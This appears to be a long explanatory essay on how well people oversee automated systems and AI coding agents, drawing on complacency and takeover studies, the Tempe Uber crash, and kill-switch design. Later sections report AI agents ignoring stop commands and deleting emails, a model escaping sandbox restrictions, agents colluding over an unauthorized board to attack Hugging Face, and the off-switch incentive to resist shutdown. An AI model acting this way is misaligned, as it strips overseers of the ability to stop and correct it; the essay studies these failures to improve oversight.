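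Professional experience offers little protection against complacency. Singh and colleagues (1998) found it in pilots, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found it in air traffic controllers. The controllers were worse at spotting two aircraft on a collision course when an automated aid had failed to flag them than when they worked without the aid, and those who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar display. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it.

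### Is trust the cause?

Bailey and Scerbo found that as a system's reliability rose, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well. They may have stopped watching because they trusted the system, but reliability could also have affected trust and monitoring separately. A person who has seen few failures has good reason to trust a system, and has also had little practice at recognizing a failure. If trust itself is the cause, then among people who use the same system, those who trust it more should monitor it less.

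Measured trust was a poor predictor of monitoring in studies by Bailey and Scerbo and by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004). Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004) concludes that trust guides how far people rely on automation but doesn't determine it. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

People's stated trust can also diverge from their behavior. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to judge whether pictures contained more orange or more blue pixels, at a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer each time. Over 300 trials, its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every trial and rated their trust after every tenth.

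Trust did not follow the assistant's accuracy in either group. Those who had started with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, even though by the end it was no better than chance. Their own accuracy fell along with the assistant's, which suggests they kept following its advice. The pictures were so hard to judge that following the advice was often sensible, so the experiment is better evidence about trust ratings than about carelessness. Still, it shows that a good first impression can last despite plenty of evidence against it. A programmer whose agent did well in its first month may keep treating it the same way after an update makes it worse.

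People's attitudes to monitoring may predict how often they check a system better than their trust does. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) surveyed 475 people about how they regard monitoring automation when they are busy, then asked how often they would check various systems in hypothetical situations. People with a more favorable attitude to monitoring tended to give less complacent answers (a correlation of −0.42), and attitudes accounted for about 18% of the variation in those answers. Attitudes helped predict the answers even after the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust machines. But this was a survey, and people who say they would check a system often may not do so at work.

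The second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that people miss failures when other work competes for their attention. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure, although they had as much reason to trust the routine as anyone else. Merritt and colleagues accordingly describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. Trust may still affect which task a busy person neglects.

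So the programmer's other work probably affects her monitoring more than her opinion of the agent does. She would notice more if she gave up that work, but she would lose the time that auto-approve saved her.

### When looking less often is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, question whether these experiments show complacency. A person with several things to watch has to divide her attention, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even if she looks as often as she should, she will miss a failure that comes and goes between two looks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, experimenters would have to work out the best rate of looking and show that she looked less often than that.

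Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" was unfair to operators. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article about safety investigations, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

The shop example shows why their argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose the programmer can check a change in one minute and always recognizes a harmful one. If one change in 200 is harmful, she spends an average of 200 minutes checking for each one she finds. If the agent improves until only one in 2,000 is harmful, that rises to more than 33 hours. Unless each harmful change also does much more damage, she has good reason to spend some of those hours on something else.

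Her calculation has two weak points, though. First, it requires her to know how often the agent fails, and she learns less about that as she checks less. If a new version of the agent handles access rules badly, she may go on checking at a rate that suited the old one. Second, the burden of checking falls on her, while the shop's customers suffer much of the harm from a leak, so the rate that is best for her could be far too low for them.

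Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of the tasks is automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than the others by this measure. This counts against the idea that these people were simply being rational. But complacency doesn't explain the pattern well either, because their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

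Duley and colleagues (1997) tested whether people missed the automation's failures simply because they seldom looked at the gauges. They put the automated task's gauges on the same part of the screen as the manual task, so participants were already looking there. People still missed the failures. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment that put the automated task in the center of the screen, which didn't help either.

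If the only problem were that people rarely looked, these changes should have solved it. Moray and Inagaki's argument could still hold if people ration attention rather than gaze, since a busy person may sensibly ignore something in plain view. But that makes the argument harder to test, because an eye tracker records only where people look. Either way, someone designing an agent's display faces the same practical problem, because the programmer may have the agent's log open next to her own work all afternoon and take in very little of it.

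The safety researcher Sidney Dekker makes a more sweeping objection with Erik Hollnagel in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argue that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that takes the place of an explanation. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, gives the example of an investigator who says that a controller missed a conflict because he was complacent and, when asked what that means, replies that the controller was self-satisfied. It objects that no one has described a psychological mechanism that produces the self-satisfaction or leads from it to a loss of vigilance. The explanation is also circular if the only evidence of complacency is that somebody missed a failure.

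This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the laboratory work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to attention, and researchers can count missed failures, record where people look and compare both with people working without automation. The researchers' predictions can also turn out to be wrong. If people had missed just as many failures with nothing else to do, that would have counted against the idea that complacency comes from competing tasks.

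Dekker's objection applies much more strongly to accident reports, whose writers often know little more than the outcome. Before calling an overseer complacent for missing an error, a company should therefore find out what else she was doing and what she could see.

### What users of a coding agent do

Claude Code users, unlike people in a laboratory, choose how closely to watch the agent. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

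Anthropic takes the gradual rise in auto-approve as a sign that trust accumulates, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may simply have been adjusting the product to their taste. Others may have been irritated by the prompts. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer recalls that he often didn't understand what Claude Code was asking permission to do, and that he quickly got annoyed at approving commands again and again. He began giving it blanket permission for many common commands, which would have raised his auto-approve rate even if his trust hadn't grown.

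The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to let it run from the start. If lighter users dropped out of the comparison, the average would rise without anyone changing their habits.

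By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules for shell commands, which removed prompts less visibly. According to Anthropic, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule that allowed any program written in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. So nearly everyone who had written a rule seems to have written a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

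These rules mean that users review less than the auto-approve figures alone suggest. A rule for all Python programs exempts risky commands along with routine ones. It also stays in force, so a user who wrote it for one tedious afternoon may have forgotten it by the next month. She still sees occasional prompts and may believe that she is reviewing what the agent does. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

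Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules while it is on, so the classifier sees commands that those rules would have let through. But a newcomer can now begin at the level of agent independence that earlier users reached only after hundreds of sessions. The share of sessions that run without prompts will therefore be a poor measure of how much people have come to trust the agent.

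### A better strategy or less oversight?

Anthropic interprets its February figures as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Another interpretation is that experienced users have given up most of their checking, and their extra interruptions make up for only a little of it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is closer to this second view, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

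The interruption rate would probably have risen somewhat even if people had become no more watchful. Users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse instead, and the share of sessions on auto-approve rose from 20% to 40% with experience. If nothing else changed, and both kinds of session have equally many turns, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approve for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, though the February data do not rule it out. If the real gap is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more often within the same mode, which would favor Anthropic's reading. Publishing the two rates separately would show how much of the rise comes from the shift to auto-approve.

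Harder tasks may also explain some of the rise, since people interrupted more often on complex ones. With agents that outside companies had built on Anthropic's models, however, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that people catch enough errors by other means.

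Turns are also an awkward unit for measuring interruptions, because some contain far more work than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to rate how much expertise users showed at their task. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 agent actions, and an expert's to about 12. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by the same amount, experienced users interrupted more often per turn but less often per action, at 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions compared with 1 for new users.

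The answer changes if the novices and experts are doing similar work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task and several other differences, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% in all. With that increase, interruptions per action would have risen by about 28%. Neither calculation is conclusive, because expertise at a task is not the same as time spent with Claude Code, but together they show that the published rise in interruptions per turn is compatible with either more or less intervention per action.

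People's reasons for interrupting give a better idea of what the interruptions achieve. The Decoder reproduces Anthropic's list of the common ones, which add up to 68%:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
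| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |
| Reasons not listed | 32% |

None of the listed reasons for interrupting is to prevent harm, though some corrections surely do prevent it, and stopping an agent that was doing too much may sometimes do so. The unlisted reasons could also include preventing harm. At least 19% of interruptions happened because the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed the requirements, which need not involve any mistake by the agent. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, experienced users interrupt to provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

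Some evidence supports the better-strategy reading. Anthropic examined sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. After adjusting for the kind of work, it found that 15% of those with expert users still ended in a success it could verify, compared with 4% of those with novices. People also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and left about 80% of the decisions about how to do it to the agent, which is a sensible way to delegate. However, the model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around, so the finding that experts steer well is partly built into the measure. An agent can also succeed at its task while making a change like number 137.

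Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as good news and the rise in interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Either interpretation could be right, since a better agent needs fewer corrections and a more alert user makes more of them. But if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, a count of interventions cannot show whether oversight is improving.

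### What would settle it

Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt 9% of turns doesn't show what share of harmful actions they stop. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 turns contain a harmful action and that an experienced user interrupts 90 of the 1,000. If she interrupted at random, she would hit 0.9 of the 10 harmful turns on average, or 9%. If she were good at noticing trouble, she might hit 6. Her interruption rate would be the same in both cases, so the 9% figure is compatible with excellent monitoring and with none. Even interrupting a harmful turn doesn't prevent the harm if the agent has already deleted the data.

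Anthropic already has some of the data needed to find out whether users stop agents before they do harm. For its comparison of flagged sessions, it had a model grade the harm, and it could also record whether the user interrupted before the harmful action, after it, or not at all. The result would probably understate how often users prevent harm, because when a user stops an agent early enough, there is no harm to grade and the session may not be flagged. A fair count would have to include the actions that the agent was about to take when the user stopped it.

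It would also help to follow the same people over time. The June study of expertise covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, an average of fewer than two sessions per person. It can show how sessions changed between October 2025 and April 2026, but not how any one user's habits changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19%, so a change in how often people intervened could reflect a change in the work they were doing.

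A planted test would show most clearly whether experience makes users better at catching harm or only readier to interrupt. With users' consent, a company could occasionally show a harmful action in the agent's log without letting the agent carry it out, and record who stopped it. The study of 1,053 testers used the same kind of harmless substitution in permission prompts. The company would test people working on their own projects, first as newcomers and again after several hundred sessions. With about 200 new and 200 experienced users, and one planted action for each, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 10% and 20%. The planted actions would have to be rare, because people watch more closely when they expect a test.

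## Can someone who has not been watching take over in time?

Suppose an alarm does go off when the agent makes change 137. The programmer has been doing other work since one o'clock and hasn't read the previous 136 changes. She can press the stop key within a second. To do anything more useful, she has to find out what the agent has been doing, whether the check really was a duplicate, and which later changes depend on its removal.

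People who have been supervising an automated system are slower and worse at taking over when it fails than people who have been doing the work themselves. Engineers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) explain in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that supervisors may detect the failure late or not at all, and may struggle to decide whether to intervene and what to do. Some of the difficulty comes from losing skills over months or years, but the problem can also arise within a single afternoon.

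### How people lose track

The problem starts when people stop paying attention to the system. They may have other work, but their minds also wander when they have nothing else to do. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot as it steered a simulated drone around obstacles. About every two minutes, they were asked on a second screen what they had just been thinking about. The share of answers unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten minutes of the session.

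Each of the 16 volunteers supervised a good autopilot, which made 5 errors in 67 maneuvers, and a bad one, which made 27. Their minds wandered about equally often with both, even though the bad one was wrong 40% of the time. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

When people's attention moves elsewhere, they lose situation awareness. They need to perceive what is happening to understand it, and to understand it to anticipate what comes next, so a person who misses one reading can be wrong about everything that follows from it. Gouraud and colleagues' 2017 review gives the example of an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed in clear weather. The crew were preoccupied with a light in the cockpit and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

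The person must then rebuild that awareness before they can act well, which takes time. Endsley and Kiris (1995) measured the delay in an experiment where an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was the change from active to passive thinking. People can accept a recommended route without working out why it is better than the others, as they would if they had to choose it themselves. People who kept more control over the decision lost less awareness.

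### Better routine work, worse recovery

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). More automation went with better performance while the system worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with lower situation awareness (−0.29).

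The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only gathered or analyzed information with automation that also chose what to do. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments had measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. Still, it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation and a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which found that people recovered less well from a failure if they had taken no part in carrying out the task.

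If the explanation is right, continuous review may not keep the programmer in the loop either. A tool that listed possible duplicates would leave her to choose which to remove, but an agent that asks permission to remove one has already chosen, and she can approve without working out why. After 136 such approvals, she might know little more about the state of the code than if she had turned on auto-approve. No experiment described here has tested this with AI agents.

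Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings like these predict how people will perform in complex real work. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, and that their behavior is essentially unpredictable. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and one that used a realistic simulation of air traffic control found no trade-off in either direction. These correlations are therefore a poor basis for predicting how much worse a given professional will do. Their direction is easier to believe, because studies of driving, a task most adults know well, point the same way.

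### How quickly drivers respond

Carmakers use a scale of automation published by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a *takeover request*, such as a sound or vibration.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval from a takeover request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention, usually braking or steering. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. A car traveling at 60 miles an hour covers about 240 feet in that time.

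Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In experiments that compared shorter and longer deadlines, drivers with the longer ones took 1.35 seconds more on average. Measured takeover time therefore reflects how urgent the situation seems as well as how fast people can react.

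Other differences have more to do with what the driver was doing before:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

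The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters most for interpreting the overall average, because most of the studies tested the same people more than once. A driver whose car fails for the first time in a year probably takes over more slowly than the average.

The average also leaves out drivers who never responded. If half the drivers in a study took over after 2.7 seconds and the other half crashed without touching the controls, the reported takeover time would still be 2.7 seconds. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

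### How long it takes to drive well again

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers under heavy mental load or time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since people react fastest when a crash is close.

Earlier reviews of takeover quality arrived at longer times. According to Zhang and colleagues, one review of eleven studies concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another of 17 studies that 10 seconds was adequate. Both figures are more than twice the 2.72 seconds that drivers take to make a first move. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe deadline because the slowest drivers cause the crashes and averages don't show how slow they are. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable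 Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that longer deadlines generally go with slower but better takeovers.

Even then the driver may not be fully back to normal. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, describes simulator studies in which people who had just taken over drove worse, responded later and swerved more sharply than people who had been driving all along. The effects seemed stronger after longer periods of automation, though it was unclear how far they would apply on real roads.

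### Drivers who do not take over

In an early study of automated highways, De Waard and colleagues (1999) had 20 people drive a simulated car that controlled its own speed. At one point the system failed and the drivers had to take over to avoid ending up 10 centimeters from the car in front, but half of them did nothing.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) shows that even drivers who are looking at the road may not take over in time. In three experiments, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that drove itself around a test track behind another vehicle, almost perfectly, for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

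In the first experiment, the test car braked by itself. Only 6 of the 30 participants steered away, and only one of those before the automatic braking began. One person was asleep. In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The researchers had tried hard to prevent this. In the second experiment, participants read that they were responsible for intervening, and the car warned them if they looked away for too long. Five of the 16 still crashed (31%), though all five had been looking straight ahead for the last five seconds. Before the third experiment, participants were told explicitly in classroom training that the car would not brake for certain obstacles, and half of them got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed (27%). *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn,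 Victor and Dozza, 2021) examined 76 drivers on the same kind of drive and found that requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't make them respond any earlier.

Several drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had expected the car to deal with the bag. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in it at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who avoided the bag. They gave these ratings after the event, so they may have been rationalizing their behavior. Some also reasoned that hitting a bag on a test track would do no harm. But an overseer of a real system could make the same mistake. The sight of the danger gave these drivers a trigger, and they noticed it. They failed at the next two steps, understanding that the car would not act and deciding to act themselves.

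An explicit request helps with both because it alerts the driver that the car needs help. In later test-track work, fewer drivers crashed in the same situation when the car issued a takeover request beforehand, even though they had been free to stop watching the road. This supports relying on a trigger instead of constant watching, as long as the car can detect that it is reaching its limits early enough to send the request.

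Recent evidence on how people supervise such cars is mixed. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment published in May 2026, found that most drivers anticipated hazards when they drove themselves. With hands-off Level 2 automation, they made their first relevant maneuver later and came closer to a collision. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that only some earlier studies showed drivers looking away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

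Experienced users may also learn where a system is likely to fail. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance. One of their most common reasons for switching it off was that they expected it to fail. A driver who takes over before a difficult junction has far more time than one who waits for the system to fail. But Nordhoff recruited mainly through online communities of Tesla enthusiasts, and we can't learn from interviews how many failures users didn't foresee. Anthropic's data on experienced Claude Code users don't show this either.

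### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car traveling at 39 miles an hour struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator, the only person on board, was responsible for watching the road and the system, and she could take control at any moment by steering or braking.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

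With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms. The operator was supposed to be the safeguard during that second, but the car alerted her only after that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

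The operator looked down toward the center console about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it.

The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber could check video of its operators but rarely did, and it had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars. The board also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired and crossed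 outside a crosswalk.

So the operator was to blame for not watching, but once she had looked away, the alarm could not have helped her. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) discusses a harder case, in which an automated car fails too suddenly for the driver to regain awareness, and people still hold the driver responsible. The Tempe operator, by contrast, could have done much better by keeping her eyes on the road. But a company that relies on someone to watch the road for hours, and seldom checks whether she does, should expect her to fail at some point.

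### The time condition

Whether someone can take over in time depends on a simple condition:

time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

The time until harm starts at the first trigger the operator can use, and the time to act includes any delay before the system responds. An operator watching the road in Tempe could have reacted to seeing Herzberg, and the board thought she would have had enough time. An operator looking at a phone had only an alarm, which came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The fastest average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' collection was more than three times as long.

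Even if the condition holds on average, many people can still respond too late. Suppose drivers take 2.72 seconds to respond on average, with a standard deviation of one second (assumed here for illustration), and their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If harm comes after 2.72 seconds, about 43% of drivers respond too late. If it comes after 4 seconds, about 10% do, and after 5 seconds, about 3%. These figures exclude drivers who never respond, and more time doesn't necessarily help them.

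Suppose a faulty trading program loses $5,000 a second and the firm can bear a loss of $1 million. Its overseer then has 200 seconds to stop it. If she needs 30 seconds to notice the problem, five minutes to find the cause and 10 seconds to act, the firm loses $1.7 million. If she may stop the program first and investigate afterwards, she needs only 40 seconds and the firm loses $200,000. Permission to stop the program before finding the cause can therefore matter more than having a faster overseer. But this works only if stopping is reasonably safe. A halted trading program may leave the firm holding shares that keep losing value, and a driver who stops suddenly in a fast lane may cause a crash.

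The time before an AI agent's action causes harm varies enormously between actions. If the shop's agent works at a steady pace, it makes change 137 at about 3:44. If the new version goes live at five o'clock, the programmer has 76 minutes. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect. They had just directed the agent's work and were handling short functions. Someone returning from other work would probably need longer, but 76 minutes may well be enough.

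If the shop instead published each change five minutes after it passed the tests, she would probably not have time to understand the problem, but she could still halt the release. If the agent deleted the customer database, the harm would take only seconds. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so an agent finishes much of its work before a person who has looked away can read it.

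A company can therefore give an overseer time to intervene by delaying an action's effect, for example by holding every release until the evening. Where it can't do that, the agent has to ask before acting. Continuous review has a real advantage over the ability to intervene here, because the overseer can take as long as she needs while the agent waits for an answer. But she may not use that time. The testers who approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands could have stopped to think about each one.

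None of the studies of AI agents discussed so far measured takeover itself, which is the main gap in the evidence. Anthropic counts how often people interrupt, but it hasn't reported how long after a harmful action they do so, or whether they then fix the problem. An experiment could have programmers turn to other work for ten minutes, an hour or a day while an agent carries on, then alert them to a defect. It should separately record the time to the first action and to a correct repair, and count the people who never respond. A comparison group would approve each action, to show whether review keeps people better informed.

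Results from driving can't fill this gap, because taking over is harder for the programmer in one way and easier in another. A driver who looks up sees the road as it is now, which is most of what she needs to know, while the programmer has to reconstruct hours of work from a log. But if the programmer has paused the agent, the code doesn't change while she reads it. If she hasn't, the agent will make about nine more changes in the 10.8 minutes she spends on change 137.

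## Will the system stop when told, and can the damage be undone?

The programmer can take her time over change 137 only if the agent pauses when she tells it to. In February 2026, an agent used by Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did not pause when told to.

Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks, but deleted more than 200 messages from her main inbox. It carried on after she sent commands to stop from her phone, so she rushed to the computer it was running on. She published screenshots of the commands, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*,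 which summarizes a TechCrunch report. She believed that the larger inbox had triggered *compaction*, in which an agent condenses its record of the conversation to make room for more, and that the condensed record had lost her instruction to wait. The account is her own and the cause is her guess, but the screenshots are good evidence that messages from her phone didn't stop the agent.

### What stopping an agent involves

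An agent consists of an AI model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that a convincing instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. A message typed into the conversation goes to the model, which may or may not follow it. Shutting down the harness works even if the model ignores the message. Yue could reach only the conversation from her phone and had to cross the house to reach the harness.

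In November 2026, OpenAI announced a stop control for its research that works whether or not the model obeys. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system, Control Room. Every research job has an ID, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that ID still has permission. A stop order cuts off the job's access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, the software refuses every request, which is called *failing closed*. Yue's safeguard failed open, because the agent was free to act once the instruction was gone.

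The 35 seconds start when the order arrives, so they don't include the time someone takes to give it. In September, an internal OpenAI model got around the internet restrictions on its *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software, and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. The run had not stopped automatically as expected, and OpenAI said this caused confusion about whether it should have.

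OpenAI already had a rule for such doubts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and that staff would have to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule covered the September run, the run should have ended within about an hour. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that when a company buys its agents from a vendor, it can also be unclear which of the two has the authority to shut the agents down.

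Stopping the model also does not stop the processes it has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that under Control Room, the surrounding research process may continue without further output from the model. If the shop's agent had launched a script to copy customer records to another server, the script would keep copying them after the agent stopped.

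Stopping one agent may leave others running. In July 2026, according to an investigation cited by Homeland Security Newswire, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Stopping one of the 700 would have achieved little. Control Room cuts off every model working under the same job ID, which deals with copies as long as they share that ID. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization orders a whole team of agents to stop, then checks that none is still active or able to get into its systems.

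Finally, the agent needs a safe state to stop in. Suppose a programmer stops the agent while it is moving a shop's orders from an old database table to a new one. The shop's software can't find the half that has already moved, so the shop is worse off than if the agent had finished or never begun. Database engineers prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For longer jobs, somebody has to decide in advance where it is safe to stop. *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, guidance from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, pairs kill switches with rollback to "the last known safe state".

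### The off-switch game

An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to keep people from switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

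Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

If the robot waits, and she blocks every bad action and allows every good one, the −50 becomes 0 and the average rises by 5 to 9. The robot gains because it learns from her decision whether the action is good. A robot that was already certain would gain nothing, and would lose if she might block a good action by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines an appropriate amount of uncertainty about what people want, though they add that too much makes a machine less useful.

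The gain depends heavily on how good the human is. Someone who blocks only 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, raises the average to just

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.864 × (−50) = 4.68.

Even that small gain assumes that she never refuses a good action and that her time costs nothing. Refusing about 7.6% of good actions would cancel it. For a reviewer who catches 5% of bad actions, like the testers who had answered 50 or more prompts, refusing 3% of good ones is enough. These thresholds are a little low, since an agent can often find another way to do something useful after a refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more extreme example of a poor overseer, a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

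Their own model of human error is too generous for permission prompts, however. It assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

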